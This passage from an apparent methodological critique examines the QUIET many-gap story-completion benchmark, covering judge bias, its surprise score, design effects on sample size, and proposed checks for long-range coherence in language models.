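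The preference can extend to answers from other models in the judge's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge pairs of answers they had not written themselves. To avoid mistaking quality for bias, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

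Nobody has measured such a bias in QUIET, but a tiny one would be enough to change the ranking. Claude Opus would have overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro for second place if it had scored its own story about 0.08 points higher out of 5 on average. It may equally have scored itself too high already. Replacing the three judges with models from families that didn't compete would remove this doubt.

### What the surprise score rewards

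In *Calibrated Surprise*, a choice is surprising if an ideal reader would have thought it improbable. QUIET instead measures how much an answer differs from those of other models. Zou and Xu made the change because a language model's probabilities depend heavily on how common the words are, so a dull idea in rare words could look surprising. But the new measure can also overrate a dull idea if no other model used it. If eleven models wrote the same brilliant twist and the twelfth wrote that the narrator had amnesia, the amnesia answer would get the highest surprise score.

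GPT-3.5's results show this problem in practice. It had the lowest satisfaction score but the second-highest surprise score, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Zou and Xu acknowledge that the method probably mistakes the difference between generations for creativity, but they argue that GPT-3.5 still came last because so many of its answers didn't fit. Multiplying by zero does remove the surprise bonus from an answer that fails completely, but a mediocre answer keeps part of it. GPT-3.5's surprise scores added about 2.7 points to its total.

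Across the twelve models, average surprise and average satisfaction correlate at about −0.5. With so few models this could be chance, but we would expect it if some answers are unusual because they are wrong. Zou and Xu argue that surprise adds separate information because the models rank differently on the two scores. Including surprise does change the results, lifting GLM-5.1 from ninth place on satisfaction to third overall. But Zou and Xu did not ask readers whether they found GLM's story more surprising.

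An old model may also stand out because newer ones have become more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and found that their answers to open-ended prompts had grown more similar. Researchers disagree about how alike models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticizes a well-known study for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt will look alike in that comparison even if they express different ideas.

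Dividing by the largest distance can also give a model a large bonus for a trivial difference in wording. If all twelve models give nearly the same answer, with distances between 0.01 and 0.02, their surprise scores after the division run from 0.5 to 1, the same as if the distances had been between 0.4 and 0.8. Adding or removing a model changes the average answer, and therefore every model's score.

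Asking a judge to rate surprise would probably not be better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, a model's ratings of surprise in human-written stories were almost uncorrelated with people's (Kendall's tau of 0.01). Seven automatic measures did little better at predicting people's ratings of creativity and related qualities, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. QUIET's measure was not among them, but these results are a good reason to test it against readers' judgments before relying on it.

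Zou and Xu suggest excluding much older models from the average, or measuring distance from selected human answers. The first change would deal with the GPT-3.5 case but not the brilliant twist. The second would at least stop a model's score from depending on which other models were tested, though a poor answer can also be far from a good human one.

### Whether later groups are harder

According to Zou and Xu, the constraints accumulate as the story goes on, so the room for good answers steadily shrinks. If so, satisfaction should fall from group to group. These are the averages over the twelve models:

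| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Scores fall through group 5 and then recover, and the last group is the second easiest. Zou and Xu treat the low scores in groups 3 to 5 as support for their theory, arguing that constraints are densest there. This conflicts with their description of constraints as only accumulating.

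The groups also differ in length and requirements, so even a steady fall would have been hard to interpret. For example, having to find a backup object of an "archival" kind is odd anywhere in a story. A fairer test would give models the same group twice, once after their own earlier answers and once with the author's text in the earlier gaps. If they did better with the author's text, their own earlier answers had made the group harder.

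### The people who stopped

In March 2026, before Zou and Xu had designed the scoring, a collaborator gave the same story to 135 members of an invitation-only online community for people who enjoy literary writing. They had no time limit. The results fell into three categories:

| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped partway | 100 | 74% |
| Finished, but with obvious choices, such as a detective with amnesia | 31 | 23% |
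| Finished and made the shortlist | 4 | 3% |

Some of the volunteers who stopped said their earlier choices had left them unable to continue. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gaps are linked, because it is the problem the design should cause. But filling 36 gaps is a lot of work, and volunteers may have stopped for other reasons. A comparison group given an equally long story with unconnected gaps would show how many stopped because of the links.

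All twelve models filled every gap. Zou and Xu infer that models lack a human ability to notice when a story has become impossible to complete. However, the models were following a prompt that told them to replace all the gaps and produce a complete, readable story. A test of whether models recognise a dead end would have to let them stop or change an earlier answer, and record when they did.

The pilot also can't show how models compare with people. Zou and Xu write that the best model's score of 8.69 is well below expert human performance, but they never scored the human answers. The task's author chose the four shortlisted stories and had to edit all of them lightly. Those stories might have scored above or below 8.69 under QUIET's formula. Zou and Xu acknowledge that the pilot is only qualitative and plan a larger study that scores both people and models.

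### Planned repairs to the judging

Zou and Xu attribute the low agreement between judges to the different standards they apply. They ruled out the marking scale as the cause because alpha was almost the same with three levels (0.273) as with six (0.270), but they didn't test a yes-or-no scale. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), moving from three levels to two raised agreement between people and model judges by about 20 percentage points, although some of that increase is because raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer options.

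The next version of QUIET will replace the marks with 56 yes-or-no questions, 37 of them compulsory. One question is whether the object can store information, which is more definite than whether it has an "archival" character. Judges will also see sample answers marked by human experts, so that every judge starts from the same standard. Zou and Xu have specified six experiments to test these changes.

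The yes-or-no questions conflict with the team's earlier work. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) describe how their team once divided creative quality into six dimensions with several layers of sub-dimensions, and had annotators score each one. The scheme failed because annotators often felt that a paragraph didn't work but couldn't assign the fault to any one item. They concluded that using fewer dimensions wouldn't help. In the QUIET paper, they answer that a checklist is harmful for guiding or training a writer but useful for marking a finished text. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the failed scheme was also used for marking. A better defence is that the new questions concern facts in the story, while the old dimensions were abstract.

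Evidence from other tests is mixed. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82 by giving them a fixed checklist for each question. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a judge's marks. Even a large rise in agreement may not mean better marking, because judges can agree on the wrong standard. When Han and Kim rewrote the clauses that judges disagreed about most, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069 on news summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not rise. On the other two datasets, neither clearly improved.

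Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and human marks to decide what those clauses should mean. If they are right, the expert examples are the more important half of Zou and Xu's plan. Zou and Xu also intend to have experts mark the models' answers independently, which would directly measure for the first time how closely QUIET's automatic scores follow human judgement.

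## Whether many-gap stories measure long-range coherence

Even if QUIET's judges agreed perfectly, a model might still score well by fitting each answer only to the sentences beside it. The linked gaps in many-gap stories are meant to prevent this, but whether they do depends on how much text remains and what the judges check.

### What linked gaps add

Most cloze tests only require solvers to be consistent with the author's text. In a many-gap story, solvers also have to be consistent with what they wrote in earlier gaps. If a solver writes that Omar swam for his school, the ending they write must not contradict this. Writing a long story requires a similar kind of consistency, and models do contradict themselves when they write one.

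*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested long-range coherence in interactive stories based on 100 film synopses. One model narrated while another played a character who could try anything. For instance, if a guard carried the only key, the player might steal it, break down the door or falsely claim to have it already. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a factual conflict in only 42% of cases.

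A solver can avoid contradictions by committing to very little. If it describes the object QUIET's narrator carries as "a small thing my grandmother gave me", the object fits in any pocket, and hardly anything later can contradict the description. Linked gaps therefore test consistency only if early answers have to be specific and the scoring compares them with later ones. QUIET's total score doesn't yet include a direct comparison between early and later answers.

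Many-gap stories also let later text constrain earlier gaps. The retrospective sensitivity that Zou and Xu define measures how much it does so:

information added by the later text / information from the whole text

Suppose again that the whole story narrows 16 equally likely objects to two, which takes 3 bits of information. If the text up to the gap leaves eight objects, it supplies 1 bit and the later text supplies the other 2, so the sensitivity is 2/3. A solver who ignored the later text would choose one of the two suitable objects only a quarter of the time.

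But later text isn't necessarily distant, because the next sentence could supply both bits. Zou and Xu don't estimate the sensitivity of QUIET's own gaps. A model that writes its answers in order has the author's later sentences as context but not its own later answers, so those answers can't constrain an early gap unless the model plans ahead or revises.

The third advantage is that free-form answers leave no distractors for a model to exploit, which is also true of single-gap infilling. A model can still exploit the scoring by giving stock answers or writing in a style the judges prefer.

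### When nearby text is enough

The text around the gaps may supply the plot by itself. In QUIET's first group of gaps, one constraint is that ordinary people can't do the job. The narrator already says this in the surrounding text, so the story meets the constraint almost regardless of what the solver writes. The same passage states another of the group's five constraints, that the narrator always carries the object, and strongly suggests two more, that the job depends on the narrator's condition and that it involves something others couldn't bear. This may be one reason models scored highest on that group.

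A test maker can choose gaps where the story could go several ways and then measure how well a solver does with only the nearby sentences. This is better than removing more of the text, which also removes facts that the answers should agree with. In the exam-based test with a shared pool of sentences, BERT filled two-thirds of the gaps using only the nearby sentences.

Written constraints cause a different problem if solvers can see them. A solver who reads "the object must fit in a coat pocket" beside a gap doesn't need to remember or infer anything about the object's size. The obvious solution is to show the constraints only to the judges. The prompt Zou and Xu quote doesn't mention the constraints.

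Hidden constraints can be unfair, though, because a solver may lose marks for breaking a rule that nothing in the story implies. QUIET's requirement that a backup object have an "archival" character might be such a rule. Test makers could give the story to readers who haven't seen the constraints, ask them what each answer must satisfy, and keep only the constraints that most of them infer.

When gaps depend on one another, scoring can also count one mistake several times. Suppose a story has ten gaps and the last eight depend on the second. One solver fills the first gap correctly, gets the second wrong, and then writes eight answers that are fully consistent with that mistake. Another gets the first two right but forgets them, and fills half of the remaining gaps correctly by luck. If the judges mark every answer against the author's constraints, the consistent solver scores one out of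 ten and the forgetful solver scores six.

Mathematics teachers deal with this by giving credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake. Judges could similarly mark each answer against the solver's own earlier answers, which would give the consistent solver nine out of ten. Alternatively, the tester could restore the author's text after each group of gaps, so that everyone starts the next group with the same story. But solvers would then no longer have to stay consistent with their answers from earlier groups, and testing that consistency is the main reason for linking the gaps.

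### How many measurements one story contains

Thirty-six linked gaps provide much less evidence than 36 separate questions. If a model misunderstands the story or makes a bad early choice, that one error affects many of its answers. Researchers have the same problem when they study pupils from one class or, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains, individuals from one farm or village. Members of a group resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated individual would.

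*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + r × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of gaps in each story and r is the correlation between scores on gaps in the same story. Dividing the number of gaps by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent gaps that would be equally informative. For 36 gaps correlated at 0.3,

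design effect = 1 + 0.3 × 35 = 11.5

effective sample size = 36 / 11.5 ≈ 3.1

So the 36 gaps are worth about three independent ones. Adding more gaps to the same story hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3 in this case. Spreading the same number of gaps over more stories helps a great deal:

| Arrangement of 36 gaps | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
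| 1 story with 36 gaps | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 stories with 9 gaps each | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| 12 stories with 3 gaps each | 1.6 | 22.5 |
| 36 stories with 1 gap each | 1.0 | 36.0 |

Suppose a model fills 60% of the 36 gaps acceptably. If the gaps were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 36), or about 8 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 3.1, it is about 28 points, so the score is almost useless for predicting how the model would do on other stories.

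The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but results from ordinary reading tests make it plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for tests with several questions about each passage. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has three or four, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. These increases imply correlations of very roughly 0.5 and 0.1. The correlation between linked gaps could be higher, because their answers depend on each other, while the answers to questions about a shared passage usually don't.

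One story isn't enough to estimate the effect of grouping, because Miller's formula relies on how far each story's average score lies from the overall average. With a single story, these two averages are identical and the formula gives a standard error of zero. A few stories may not be enough either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem, including Miller's, fail on tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

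Comparisons between models are less affected than the scores themselves. A hard story lowers every model's score, so Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question, which removes the difficulty they share. This doesn't remove the effect of one model's unlucky early choice. Repeated attempts can average that out, but you still can't tell whether a model is good at keeping stories consistent or just suited to that particular story.

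Stronger links between a story's gaps make it a better test of consistency, but they make the gaps less independent. The only real solution is to write more stories, which is expensive when an expert has to write the constraints for each one.

### Four checks

Four experiments could help separate long-range skill from local skill. Each compares answers to the same gap after a change elsewhere in the story.

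The tester could first scramble the other sentences, leaving the gap and its immediate neighbours in place. A solver who relies on the order of distant events should then do worse. But shuffling moves a fact without removing it, as the experiments with human readers showed, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the solver ignored distant text.

Researchers ran similar experiments on word prediction in two studies that predate current models. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that shuffling words more than 50 tokens before the target had no effect on an LSTM's predictions. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), shuffling text more than about 2,000 tokens back hardly affected a newer model, and replacing it with random text hurt only slightly more. But distant text did help the model predict some words, such as those that had appeared there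 but not nearby. An average over all words hides such cases, so anyone designing a test of long-range coherence has to choose the gaps carefully.

The second check removes distant context by showing the solver only the paragraph with the gap, while the judges mark the answer as part of the full story. This is the many-gap counterpart of the ending-only baseline. For QUIET, a tester could give a model each of the seven groups in a separate conversation and then combine the answers. The narrator's object would probably change from one group to the next, so scores should fall sharply after the first group. If they don't, the judges aren't checking whether the answers agree.

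The third check changes one early fact and leaves everything near the gap alone. Suppose a model writes many endings for each of two versions of Omar's story, one in which he never learned to swim and one in which he swam for his school. The tester then calculates

shift = P(Omar swims back | he can swim) − P(Omar swims back | he cannot)

If the character swims back in 80% of the endings to one version of the opening and 10% of the endings to the other, the shift is 70 percentage points. A model whose endings don't depend on the opening has a shift of about zero, even if those endings sound sensible. The same method can test whether a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. The tester edits one early answer, has the model fill the later gaps again, and checks for the changes that should follow from the edit.

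Finally, the tester could vary the distance between the gap and the evidence, for example by placing the fact about swimming 100, 1,000 or 10,000 words earlier. The story's total length should stay the same, because extra material might confuse the solver. Repeating the third check at each distance would show how far back a fact can be and still affect the answer.

Researchers have run the first two checks, or close variants, on several tests with single or separate gaps. Researchers testing BERT on the Story Cloze Test shuffled the story's sentences and removed them one at a time. The exam-based test's makers cut its passages down to the neighbouring sentences. Human participants took the Children's Book Test with and without the earlier text. The clearest examples of the third check come from studies of contradictions, which use stories without gaps. Zou and Xu ran none of the four checks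 on QUIET.

### Changing one fact in a complete story

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from earlier research on human readers. In one pair, Mary has either been a strict vegetarian for ten years or never worries about her diet. She later orders a cheeseburger and fries, which contradicts only the first version.

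The team tested whether six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, could tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones, where guessing would be right half the time. They measured the perplexity of the critical sentence, which should be higher when the sentence contradicts the opening. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise incoherent stories from a model's internal activity, and had each model rate every story's coherence from 1 to 7.

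| Model | Perplexity of the critical sentence | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.0% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
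| Qwen 3 8B | 77.2% | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Probes of every model's internal activity at the critical sentence separated the stories better than the model's ratings did. De Langis and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal activity registers contradictions that the ratings don't reflect. But the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled stories and applied exactly where the contradiction occurred.

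A fairer comparison uses the probes at the end of the story, since the models also gave their ratings after reading everything. These probes averaged 70%, compared with 67% for the ratings, and two of the six models did better with their ratings. Most of the apparent gap between what the models encode and what their ratings reflect is therefore gone by the end of the story. A model may still be able to access the information at the earlier position, but a probe at the last word can't detect it there.

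De Langis and colleagues also tested whether the probes had detected contradiction or only surprise. They added explanations to the incoherent stories, for example that Mary's friend Joan had mistaken her for someone else who was a vegetarian. The cheeseburger is then no longer a contradiction, though most of the misleading information remains. Probes separated the explained stories from the incoherent ones 41–64% of the time, not much better than guessing.

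The team suggests that the models may have encoded that an event was unexpected, but not that it was inconsistent with the story. However, if the probes detected only surprise, they should have separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, in which the cheeseburger is unremarkable. They did so only 43–54% of the time. The explained stories seem to fall between the other two kinds, but with so few stories it's hard to say more.

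Models were also better at noticing events that clashed with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than behaviour that clashed with a character's established traits. General knowledge helps only with the first kind of clash. A tester who changes an early fact should therefore choose one that only the story establishes, such as whether a character can swim.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) used language models to create contradictions in longer stories. They took a fact from the first act, had a model rewrite the story as though the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. They used only moderately important facts, because changing a trivial one might affect nothing later and changing a central one could make the whole story nonsensical. Human readers accepted about 70% of the contradictions as real.

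Models then had to classify each story by whether it contained a contradiction. A program that checked pairs of sentences for contradictions scored 53%, close to chance, because sentences that seem contradictory in isolation may be consistent in the full story. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 76%, the same as a group of English students.

Claude's accuracy fell to 56% on a second set of stories that were nearly four times as long. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the second set contained different stories, all fairy tales. But a tester could easily turn the method into a cloze test by removing a later event that depends on the changed fact and checking whether a model's replacement agrees with the first act.

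### Contradictions in long generated stories

Testers can also let a model write an entire story and then look for contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. For 395 of the prompts, the beginning and ending are fixed and the model writes everything between them, as if filling one long gap. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages.

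GPT-5 had the fewest detected errors, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worst model, LongAlign-13B, had 3.66. Most models made more errors when they invented a story from a minimal premise than when the prompt supplied more of the text or plot. This suggests that filling gaps in a mostly complete story is an easier test of consistency than writing one from scratch.

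Li and colleagues also measured how far each contradiction was from the fact it contradicted. The average distance was 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30% for those about dates, but only 5% for confusions about who was narrating. They concluded that errors about time and place reflect a failure of long-range memory. The distances alone don't show this, because two points chosen at random in a story are on average a third of its length apart. If models were equally likely to contradict a fact at any distance, the average would also be about a third. The fourth check would settle the question by comparing how often models contradict nearby and distant facts.

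The automatic checker found only 550 of the 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 stories. About 88% of its reports were correct, which implies roughly 70 false alarms, or one for every three stories. GPT-5's own stories averaged only 0.09 reported errors each, so false alarms could make up a large share of its score. Some of the supposed false alarms may have been real mistakes that nobody had planted.

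Two professional novelists found only 171 of the same 1,000 contradictions. They each read all 200 stories in two days, for a dollar a story, so more careful readers would probably do better. Still, the result suggests that expert judgement may be an unreliable standard for many-gap stories, because an expert who reads a long story once may miss many contradictions and give an inconsistent answer full marks. The changed-fact check avoids this problem because the tester knows in advance which fact matters and what to look for.

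### What other tests cover

The many-gap design is worth repairing because other tests appear to measure long-range coherence poorly. In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) compared 78 tests related to understanding narrative with a list of fifty tasks drawn from literary theory, such as identifying characters' motives, putting events in order and judging how suspense develops. They estimated that existing tests covered only 27% of these tasks well, with almost nothing on events, style, perspective or how a story reveals information.

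The estimate depends on what counts as a test. Hamilton and colleagues excluded 39 of the 78 tests because their data wasn't openly available, and they required tests to be easy to run on any model. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how important each task is for understanding a story, so the tasks that make up 27% of the list may account for a larger or smaller share of that understanding.

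The figure also doesn't measure how well existing tests cover long-range coherence, because the list has no separate entry for agreement between distant parts of a story. Hamilton and colleagues note that treating tasks separately understates how much they depend on each other. A many-gap story could help with this, since a single choice of object in QUIET affects the narrator's job, the plot and what can happen later. It would also add to the few tests that accept more than one answer, as nearly all the tests in the survey had a fixed answer key.
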